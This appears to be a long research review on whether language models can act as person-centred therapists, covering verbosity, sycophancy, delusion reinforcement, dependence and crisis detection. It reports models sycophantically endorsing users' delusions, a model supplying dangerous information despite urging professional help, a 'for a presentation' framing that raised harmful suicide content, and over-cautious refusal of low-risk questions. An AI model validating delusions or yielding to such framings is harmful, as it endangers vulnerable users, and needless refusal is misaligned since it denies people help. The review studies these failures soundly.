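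In an ordinary chat window, the user has to start every exchange. The model therefore appears to follow the client, but it can't wait for him to continue. A therapist can stay silent, and the client may then say something he wasn't sure he would say. If a client stops typing to a model for five minutes because he is crying, the model receives no input. If he sends "I don't know" and would have gone on after a pause, he gets a paragraph in return.

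Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, studied recordings from an addiction clinic in India. Motivational interviewing is a client-centred method whose goal is to help people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. In 34 sessions, the psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words long, and clients typically said 1.8 words for every word the psychiatrist said.

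Models tend to reverse that ratio and write more than the client. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models talk to seven simulated carers who had each just learned that a relative had dementia. The models wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 words for every word from the carer. Average reply length ranged from 276 words for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 587 for Mistral-Medium. Mistral-Medium also started solving problems too early about four times per conversation, compared with once or less for the other three models.

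GPT-5.4 was the only judge of what counted as too early, and a real carer might well want information at such a moment. But the word counts don't depend on the judge, and length matters because even a sympathetic 300-word reply inevitably raises several topics. The client then has to choose among them or make an effort to return to his own.

### How models compare with therapists

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same two scripted scenarios to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. In one, a client's family and girlfriend were in conflict, and in the other, a client with depression and social anxiety became suicidal. The researchers coded the replies with the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, a standard list of techniques from different schools of therapy. The table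 gives the average number of times therapists and chatbots used the five interventions on which they differed significantly.

| Intervention | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Teaching (psychoeducation) | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The chatbots also wrote far more than the therapists, averaging 1,415 words in total against 393. Most of the therapists thought therapy was "inquiry rather than advice". One compared the chatbots' directive replies to those of a trainee who wants to help and so tells clients what to do. When the client became suicidal, the therapists thought a directive manner was needed, but the chatbots became tentative.

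The client's messages were fixed in advance, so the client could not answer even a good question. The chatbots also date from May 2024. The therapists did not set a standard for person-centred therapy, since they made three suggestions each on average and Rogers would have counted many of their questions as probing. A chatbot that matched them would still be too directive for his therapy.

Chiu and colleagues found much the same in earlier models. Their framework, BOLT, sorts what a therapist says into 13 behaviours: six kinds of reflection, three kinds of question, problem-solving, planning, normalising and psychoeducation. They used it to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models with human therapists, and judged quality against 259 motivational interviewing conversations that others had labelled as good or poor.

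All four models did more problem-solving than the average human therapist, by between 8.5 percentage points (the smaller Llama model) and 31.9 (GPT-4). They even did more than the therapists in the poor conversations. Three of them did more of it when clients shared negative emotions, which is when a person-centred therapist would be most careful to stay with the feeling. The models also reflected more than the average therapist did, but they went on to give advice.

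Some evidence points in the other direction. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) had four models answer 11,565 posts from people seeking advice online, and compared each answer with the highest-scoring human reply. The models hedged more and gave fewer instructions. When a woman described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top human reply called it abuse and told her to leave, while the model asked whether she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

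This shows that models can be less blunt than people on the internet, which is a low standard. A gentle tone is poor evidence that a model is following the client, because the model's question steers the woman towards talking to her partner, possibly at some risk to herself, while sounding as though it leaves the decision to her.

### The moves that newer models make

In *Move by Move*, the most detailed study of recent models, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical psychologists to define ten "moves" a therapist can make in a turn. They then compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra with the therapists in 19 transcripts of CBT and closely related therapies.

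The researchers gave each model the transcript of a human session up to a certain point and asked it to write the therapist's next turn. They also had each model conduct whole sessions with simulated clients, so that it had no human therapist to copy. Another model labelled the moves, and its labels matched those of five licensed psychologists about as well as the psychologists' labels matched one another. The table gives the percentage of turns containing each move, averaged across the three models. One turn can contain several moves.

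| Move | What the therapist does | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading their own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks for information or detail | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or summarises | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | Offers a new explanation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Action planning | Works out a concrete next step | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
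| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Challenge | Tests a belief or discrepancy | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Support for change | Strengthens hope or motivation | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Goal setting | Chooses what to work on | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how something works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Process alignment | Checks how the work is going | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

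These models asked too many questions, whereas the older ones in the studies by Scholich and Chiu asked too few. The models may have changed, but the prompt probably explains much of the difference. It limited each reply to two sentences, told the model to do only one thing per turn, and encouraged it to explore specifics. Someone using a chatbot without that prompt would probably get more advice and longer replies.

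The gap in shared understanding is also likely to be smaller than it looks. Under the labelling rules, a lone "okay" counted as shared understanding, and therapists say "okay" far more often than a model is likely to write it.

In person-centred therapy, replacing advice with questions solves only part of the problem, because questions can also direct the client. In one transcript, a client says his marriage has ended and he feels very down and anxious. Nearly all the models' replies were requests for information, such as how long ago the divorce had happened. The human therapist was no less directive in proposing to focus on the depression, and a person-centred therapist would have avoided both approaches.

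The models' rate of interpretation is more worrying. When they led their own sessions, they offered explanations of their own in 14.3% of turns, about four times as often as the human therapists did. Interpretation is easy to mistake for deep listening, but Rogers ruled it out because it replaces the client's own account of themselves with the therapist's.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to steer the models. They turned each move into a tool, meaning a function that a model can call, and required the model to call at least one before replying, so that it had to choose a kind of reply before writing it. This cut the average gap between the models' use of each move and the humans' from 7.8 percentage points to 4.2. Listing the same moves in the prompt only reduced it to 7.3. With the tools, GPT 5.6 Terra improved most, from 9.3 to 2.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 least, from 9.5 to 7.5.

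Those gaps come from the test in which models continued a human session, where inquiry fell from 64.4% to 44.1% of turns and shared understanding doubled to 36.4%. When the models led their own sessions, the tools made much less difference. Inquiry fell only from 46.0% to 43.2%, and interpretation stayed at 14.3%. This test is closer to how people use chatbots, so the headline result probably overstates how much the tools would help them.

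The target was also the behaviour of CBT therapists. A developer who wanted a person-centred model could presumably remove the tools for challenge, interpretation and action planning, but Baldo and colleagues didn't test this.

### Whether prompting or training can hold a model to following

Prompts can change single replies. Jha and colleagues developed a detailed prompt for motivational interviewing and tried it on ten models. In 96 test conversations, no model did anything the method forbids, such as confronting clients. The best three then wrote replies for the 34 clinic sessions, with over 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. Even with the prompt, their replies were much longer than the psychiatrist's, at 27 to 46 words.

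However, the models in this study never saw their own earlier replies. At each turn, they read the psychiatrist's conversation so far and added one reply, which the researchers then left out of the conversation. A model that has read forty turns of good practice can imitate them. Baldo and colleagues found that models readily continue what a human therapist has started but seldom start it themselves, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would keep to the method with only its own replies to follow.

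Results with simpler prompts were mixed. When Chiu and colleagues asked for less problem-solving, GPT-4's fell from 47.6% to 26.5%, but GPT-3.5's barely changed, from 40.1% to 39.2%. Newer models follow instructions better, but most users wouldn't know what to ask for, and many who ask for "a therapist" probably expect advice.

A further problem is that models can depart from their assigned personas as a conversation goes on, according to research cited by Ting, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *AROMA*. They point out that a prompt usually assigns a role at the start and gives no guidance on later turns. They sorted supporters' behaviour in 7,515 conversations into eight roles, such as reflecting, affirming and directing, and calculated how likely a supporter was to move from each role to another. Using these probabilities to guide a model at every turn reduced the difference between its mix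 of roles and that of human supporters by 70–85%.

Together with the results from *Move by Move*, this suggests that guiding the model at every turn of the conversation works better than instructing it at the beginning. Neither study shows that a model guided this way follows the client, because it could match the human mix of roles and still reflect at the wrong moments.

The client can also pull the model away from its instructions. If the man asks three times whether he should ring his sister, a person-centred therapist might reflect back how much he wants someone to decide for him. For a model, a non-directive prompt conflicts with his direct request, and its training strongly favours answering requests. Sometimes the model doesn't follow the client's lead. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), clinicians reviewed models' replies at moments when the working relationship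 was under strain. In one scenario, the client wanted to explain more of the situation, but the chatbot kept pressing them to do an activity twice a week.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, might teach the style more thoroughly than a prompt, but there is little person-centred material to train on. *E-THER* contains about five hours of person-centred sessions that one clinical psychologist held with 18 people, divided into 789 pairs of remarks and replies. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on it. One mostly produced stock phrases such as "You are not alone". The other two scored 63.5 and 58.6 on adherence to person-centred therapy. GPT-4V, which had only a prompt describing Rogers's approach, scored 60.0, and neither difference was statistically significant.

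The scoring was also crude. Software added points for phrases such as "you feel" and deducted them for phrases such as "you should", so a model could improve its score just by changing its wording. The test used single replies from two conversations, so it could not measure drift over the course of a conversation.

*LongCounsel-8* (2026), a benchmark for tracking depression across counselling sessions, cites HamRaz, a dataset of Persian person-centred therapy conversations that Abbasi and colleagues generated with language model agents in 2025. Synthetic conversations cost less to produce than real ones and raise fewer privacy problems, but a model trained on them could easily reproduce patterns from the models that wrote them.

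The safety argument for person-centred therapy is weaker if a model starts by reflecting what the user says and then drifts into advice, because the user gets directive treatment without the assessment that a CBT therapist would have done first. This could be worse than openly attempting CBT, since the user has no reason to expect an assessment and may not notice that one is missing.

### Whether reflecting also steers the client

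Critics of non-directive therapy can object that no therapist really follows the client, because reflecting is selective. The therapist's reply to the man repeated the ringing and the sickness but left out the money. The reply "You think it's only the money she's after" would also have been faithful to what he said, but it would probably have led him to talk about his sister's motives instead.

Motivational interviewing uses this effect deliberately. Therapists draw out a client's reasons for change with reflections and open questions, and Ting and colleagues describe the approach's non-directive questioning as a way of nudging people to state their own goals. So a person-centred therapist using the same methods can presumably nudge a client without meaning to.

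Reflection is never neutral, as the objection says, but some replies steer much more than others. The man can ignore a reflection or correct it, and a good therapist will follow the correction. He can also reject advice, but then he has to argue with someone who is trying to help. A therapist can also try to reflect what seems to matter most to the client, and notice when their own preferences are getting in the way.

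Models seem to have preferences of this kind. In Chiu and colleagues' study, all four models reflected clients' strengths and needs more often than even the good human therapists. If the man says that he is useless but at least got dressed today, a model with this habit will tend to reflect back that he got dressed. That reply is encouraging, but it moves him away from the feeling of uselessness before he has finished describing it.

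Jha and colleagues' results include a less obvious example of leading. In the clinic sessions, about 96% of the models' reflections were complex, meaning that they added something to what the client had said, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. Complex reflections earn higher ratings in motivational interviewing, so the models scored well. But a model that adds meaning almost every time is leading by Rogers's rule, which is to reflect only what the client has expressed. Clients may also find an added meaning harder to reject than advice, because the model presents it as a description of their own feelings.

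A human therapist's bias affects only that therapist's clients, but a popular model could steer a very large number of people in the same direction. Counting the model's suggestions wouldn't reveal this, because it could steer clients without making any, through which of their statements it reflects back. An auditor would have to compare what clients said with what the model repeated, added and left out, and judge what had mattered to each client.

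## When acceptance turns into agreement

A language model delivering person-centred therapy can fail by agreeing with the client, which may strengthen a harmful belief. This calls into question the assumption, on which the argument for person-centred delivery relies, that this therapy fails more mildly than CBT.

The difference between accepting a client and endorsing the client's beliefs can depend on two words. Another invented client, a tenant who has slept badly for weeks, tells a chatbot that the neighbours across the courtyard are watching him. The model replies, "You feel they are watching you, and you can't rest." This reflection is sound because "you feel" leaves open whether anyone is watching. He writes that their curtain moved again at midnight, and the model, now without those two words, says how exhausting it must be to have them watching at all hours. The next day he says he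 has stopped using his kitchen. The model says it makes sense to avoid the rooms they can see into, and by the weekend it is helping him work out which nights they watch.

Every reply is warm and keeps to his point of view, but the second has already lost the "as if" that Rogers considered essential to empathy. *AI Psychosis* (2026) has a real example, from a paraphrased dialogue between GPT-5 and a simulated user modelled on someone from Reddit. GPT-5 tells the user, "I love how the world itself seems to respond to you there". The word "seems" keeps a little distance from the belief, but "I love" encourages it.

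Clinical guidance on psychosis recommends that the clinician acknowledge how real and distressing the experience is, avoid agreeing with the delusion, and steer the person towards coping, safety and professional help. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls this non-collusive empathy. A model could tell the tenant that he sounds frightened and exhausted, that it can't know whether anyone is watching, and that it would like to hear what the nights are like. Rogers could have accepted all of that, but he would have been less comfortable with steering the tenant towards a doctor.

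### Why models tend to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The usual explanation is RLHF, the same training on people's preferences that probably encourages models to give advice. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that the people who rate replies have ordinary human biases towards comforting conclusions and information that supports what they already believe. A model trained on their ratings may therefore learn to validate users because validation feels good, whether or not it is accurate or helpful in the long run.

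In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Milder agreement is harder to notice than such extreme flattery, and users like it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a model that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.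 They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The researchers assigned people to the two models at random, so this is good evidence that agreement changes what people think, but it doesn't show what they did afterwards. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that in 48% of cases, models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If the unemployed man and his sister each described their quarrel to the same model, it might well tell both they were right.

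Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from training on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that such training increases sycophancy and proposes a change that would prevent the increase. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in earlier stages, when the model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Results from models trained only to predict text are mixed. If sycophancy comes partly from ordinary human writing, better raters won't be enough to remove it from a listening model.

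### How models respond to delusions

Aquilina and colleagues designed a test that separates the effect of a delusion from the effect of distress. They generated 4,200 conversations, each 16 turns long, between six models and simulated users based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each user came in two versions. Both became steadily more distressed and ended with thoughts of harming themselves or others, but only one had a delusion.

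GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion, even slightly, in under 5% of their turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53–61%. The smaller models could still recognise distress when the researchers asked them to assess it, but they were much less likely to act on it when the user had a delusion. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed users towards help in 37.2% of turns if they had no delusion, but in only 8.3% if they had one.

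The researchers also examined what happened when a model gave many replies of the same kind in a row. In conversations with a delusion, long runs of accepting the user's premise went with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (r = −0.44). In the other conversations, they went with slightly more (r = 0.26). Long runs of emotional validation went with fewer attempts in both. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each premise a model leaves unchallenged makes the next one harder to challenge, as happened with the tenant. These are correlations, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. But they suggest that accepting the premise is the particular danger when someone has a delusion, and that warmth can be a risk whether or not they have one.

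*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers took 589 excerpts, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, and had other models write the next reply in each. Another model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours in five categories. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the behaviours in four of those categories.

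| Behaviour | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, such as telling users their ideas have grand significance | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic affection | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |

Moore and colleagues chose the excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so almost any model would look better than the replies in the first column. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is fairer, and it shows a large improvement. Other recent models did much worse. Grok 4.20, for example, gave delusional replies 70% of the time.

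The models also gave more delusional replies in longer conversations. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, even after accounting for similar replies already in the conversation. Length may help explain why GPT-5.4 did worse here than GPT-5.5 did with simulated users, although they are different models. Aquilina's conversations started with no earlier messages, while Moore's put the model into one that had already gone wrong. Moore's test is closer to the situation of a user who has talked to the same chatbot for months.

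Delusions often develop gradually, and models can miss the change. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The user starts with a reasonable question about online privacy, later asks whether algorithms are influencing his friends and co-workers, and eventually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies.

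Claude Haiku 4.5 described the problem in clinical terms on day 3 and immediately advised the user to stop talking to it, which the researchers considered premature. Two versions of GPT-5.1 consistently treated the problem as clinical from the third or fourth week, but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Six older or slower models first identified a clinical problem on day 21 or later, and four never did. As the user got worse, those four gave him more emotional support.

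One of the four was Claude Sonnet 4, which Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) had found to be the safest of eight models in *The Psychogenic Machine*, a study using 16 scripted conversations. On a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it), it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.91 for all eight. The scripts probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Au Yeung's conversations lasted only 12 turns, and in half of them the user stated the delusion outright. Models did significantly worse in the other half, where the user only hinted at it. Sterna and colleagues also ran just one conversation per model, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

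Grandiose and messianic delusions, which can occur in mania, produced the worst average score in Au Yeung's test, at 1.13. None of these tests was designed around a depressed user who condemns himself, so they are poor evidence of whether a model would come to agree that he is worthless. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

### The feedback loop

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. For example, a tenant says he thinks his neighbours are watching him, and the model validates this. He takes the reply as independent confirmation from someone knowledgeable and becomes more certain. His next message reflects that certainty, and the model adapts to it because it bases its replies on the conversation so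 far. Meanwhile, he sees fewer people who might disagree.

The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to be paranoid to different degrees, and had assigned personas to the chatbot, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The simulation shows that the loop can occur in text, but it can't show how a person would respond.

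The evidence from people is mostly case reports. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in UK patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but the paper acknowledges that it is hard to infer cause from such cases and that much of the theory is speculative. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a review that found 17 possible cases in the media, none clinically validated. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) notes that nobody knows what condition most of the people in the reported cases had. It also criticises the comparison with *folie à deux*, in which a person with psychosis passes on a delusion, because a chatbot does not have psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) also treats a causal link as not yet established.

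Causation could also run the other way. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, avoid people and spend more time with a chatbot, in which case heavy use would be a symptom. Moore's transcripts show what chatbots said to people who became unwell, but not how those people would have fared without the chatbots.

There is good evidence that some models reinforce delusions in conversation, but the evidence that this causes psychosis is weak. Cheng's experiments make a causal effect more plausible because they show that a few minutes of agreement can shift the judgement of ordinary adults. However, the experiments involved everyday conflicts, and agreement may affect delusions quite differently.

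### Conversations that go in circles

Rumination means going over the same distressing thoughts repeatedly without resolving them. A client-led conversation may be particularly prone to it, because the client chooses the topic and nothing requires him to change it. The unemployed man could describe the ringing phone every night for a month and get a new, sympathetic reply each time. A human listener would probably get bored or worried, and a good one would mention it.

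No study appears to measure whether chatbots make people ruminate more. The nearest evidence is about mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative topics. The chatbot matched their emotional tone while staying somewhat more positive, and they gradually became more positive too. This counts against the idea that sympathetic conversation simply deepens a bad mood. But the study measured only how people felt at the time, and someone who ruminates may feel relieved after each conversation and start ruminating again the next day.

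A longer experiment gives some support to that worry. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those randomly assigned to emotional and personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones (−0.06 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01), though the difference is too small for most people to notice. The emotional group did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore think the conversations may have replaced something more useful rather than done direct harm.

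### Dependence on a listener who is always available

Kirk's experiment is also the best evidence on dependence. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included showing emotion, claiming lived experience and signalling personal interest in the user. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Talking about emotional topics increased reliance on the model by 8.6 points, however warm or cold the model was.

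About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers consider an early sign of dependency. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of political topics with a cold one.

Assignment was random, so the warmth and the topics probably caused the differences. But the participants came from the general population, and the model wasn't delivering therapy. A person-centred therapist wouldn't make up personal experiences or try to befriend the client, so a careful person-centred model might produce less attachment than Kirk's warmest versions.

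Studies of heavy use are harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer were lonelier at the end (β = 0.03), socialised less (β = −0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.10), after adjusting for their starting levels. The researchers randomised the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked for longer. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

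Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that they received $100 for completing the study. They are a poor model of people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

The randomised part of Fang's study partly conflicts with Kirk's. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything. This may be because people free to choose their own topics could also choose personal ones and return to whatever mattered most to them. The assigned personal topics were also set prompts, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for. If open-ended conversation encourages more dependence than a set topic, that would favour CBT, but nobody has tested this with either therapy.

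*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it intensively had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people accounted for most of the difference. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, which measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. The results fit equally well with chatbots displacing human company and with people turning to chatbots when they lack company.

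Dependence may not require a companion app or heavy use. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that a month of routine conversation with AI shifted people's preferences towards AI for emotional support. CBT offers some protection against dependence because it aims to make itself unnecessary. Rogers let the client decide when to stop, which works less well when the listener is free and available at any hour. But a developer could limit session length without departing from Rogers's method.

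### Whether the therapy or the model is at fault

Person-centred therapists can reasonably reply that this is not their therapy. A trained therapist would notice the tenant's growing certainty and keep the "as if" in their empathy. If their own doubt was getting in the way of listening, congruence would require them to say so. On this view, a model that agrees with him is doing person-centred therapy badly, just as one that lectures clients is doing CBT badly.

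This is a good defence of the therapy, but it doesn't justify giving it to a model. That depends on how the therapy fails when a model delivers it, and one possible failure is helping someone elaborate a delusion. Trying to make a model sound like a person-centred therapist may even increase this risk. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' false beliefs.

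At least one model can separate acceptance from agreement under test conditions. In representative conversations from Aquilina's study, GPT-5.5 stayed empathetic without endorsing delusions and was less dismissive than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Prompts did less for weaker models. Telling them to assess the user's distress before replying didn't reduce how often they confirmed delusions. They did better when told to assess whether the user had a delusion and then plan a response, but OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without a delusion. The model had to make an assessment here to accept someone safely, even though person-centred therapy was supposed to suit models because it needs none.

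Users can sometimes recognise the problem themselves. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, includes a category of complaints that AI confirmed or played along with paranoid, irrational or unhelpful thoughts. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions who used language models for support. The participants valued the lack of judgement but, drawing on their own experience of therapy, considered the models inadequate for crises and trauma. People who have never had therapy have less to compare the model with, and those with a delusion may be the least likely to notice that the model is agreeing too readily.

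### Whether CBT protects against agreement

CBT has an advantage here because it includes a step for questioning beliefs. A model that follows the method will prompt the tenant to consider what else could explain the moving curtain. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or take their perspective into account. Looking for alternative explanations should counteract this.

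The step only helps if the model carries it out honestly. Suppose the model asks the tenant for evidence that he is being watched, and he lists the curtain, a parked van and an advertisement that matched a private conversation. A sycophantic model thanks him for his careful observations, lists little evidence against his belief, and concludes that his concern is "well supported". It might then recommend keeping the blinds down as a coping strategy. He now has a written case for his delusion, in the language of a treatment that is supposed to test beliefs. This could be more persuasive than simple sympathy because it looks like an impartial examination.

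Professionals who reviewed CRBot, a cognitive restructuring chatbot, complained of what Wang and colleagues call "misuse of positive regard". One noted that it told a user "That's a great example" when the user hadn't really given one. In *AutoCBT* (2025), six experts compared two systems that used CBT. Both identified distorted thoughts well, but one was noticeably better at challenging them in a way that fitted the client's situation. Models seem to be better at identifying a distortion than at disputing it with the person who believes it. The model in Iftikhar's study also agreed with unhealthy beliefs despite its CBT manual.

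Disputing a delusion badly is also risky. Aquilina and colleagues note that psychiatrists question delusions only cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop trusting the psychiatrist. A language model delivering CBT that treats the tenant's belief as an ordinary thinking error could drive him away, possibly to a chatbot that agrees with him.

CBT probably offers some protection, because a model has to skip or corrupt a step to agree with a false belief, and a reviewer could look for that in the transcript. How much protection is unknown, as no study seems to have compared how often person-centred and CBT models endorse users' false beliefs. Researchers could use Aquilina's method to test this by having the same simulated users talk to one model twice, once with a person-centred prompt and once with a CBT prompt, and counting how often it confirmed the delusion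 under each.

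## Detecting an emergency and referring the client

A person-centred therapist who makes no diagnosis must still recognise an emergency. Suicidal intent, mania, abuse and serious physical illness can all come up in a conversation about something else, and the therapist then has to stop following the client and take the lead. Language models now usually detect signs that someone may be suicidal. They are much less reliable at asking about it, and a model working alone can't make sure the person gets help.

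### What the therapist has to do

Suppose the unemployed man writes that he has found a new home for his dog, paid his sister back, and feels calmer than he has in months. A model that followed Rogers's rule would reflect the calm, because that is the feeling he expressed. But people who have decided to end their lives sometimes put their affairs in order and feel relieved. A therapist would therefore ask him directly whether he is thinking of suicide, even though he may be getting better.

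After noticing a warning sign and asking about it, the therapist has to judge how urgent the danger is by finding out whether the client has a plan, how soon he might act on it and whether anyone is with him. The therapist then has to get him human help, which could mean staying on the phone while he calls a friend, arranging a same-day assessment or sending an ambulance.

Other emergencies have different signs. A client with mania may feel wonderful and report no distress. A client who is being abused may only mention that their partner checks the phone bill. Tiredness that a client attributes to grief may be caused by a treatable illness.

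### Replies to single messages

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), the Stanford researchers who called crisis care the bare minimum for a therapist, also tested whether language models can provide it. For *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, they wrote two short messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. In some messages the suicidal intent was hidden, and the client mentioned a painful setback, then asked a factual question whose answer could be dangerous.

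Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, compared with less than 80% for GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models and about 50% for a group of commercial therapy bots. The models responded appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal messages about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so for delusions only about 45% of the time. In reply to one disguised request for dangerous information, GPT-4o urged the client to contact a professional but supplied the information anyway.

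One message came from a client who believed they were dead. All of the models asked to hear more, but none told the client they were alive. Noni, a bot on the support platform 7 Cups, sympathised with the client's "difficult feelings after passing away". Noni reflected the client's feelings, as a Rogerian therapist would, but dropped the "as if" that Rogers considered essential to empathy and treated the death as real. The scoring was strict, though, and a therapist who said "It feels to you as though you have died" would also have failed.

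Moore and colleagues also looked for stigma by describing people with different conditions and asking whether the model would work with them, befriend them or live next door to them. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Most of the models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. If the same bias affects how models respond to users, some people at high risk may get worse help. The researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict behaviour.

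These models are now old, and the test used only ten messages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, on four published sets of prompts. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. All the models scored close to 100% on plainly dangerous requests and on conversations in which someone gradually tries to trick the model into giving information about suicide methods. Results on a third set were very different. The table shows how often each model produced harmful content about suicide and self-harm, first with the original prompts and then with the added claim that the answer was for a presentation.

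| Model | Original prompts (%) | "For a presentation" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0 | 54.0 |

A near-perfect score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the next, and a newer version isn't always safer. Ash did best, but caution may explain part of its lead. In the fourth set, which consisted of questions about suicide, it directly answered only 5% of those that clinicians had rated very low in risk, while GPT-5 answered all of them. Not answering harmless questions may discourage people from bringing up suicide.

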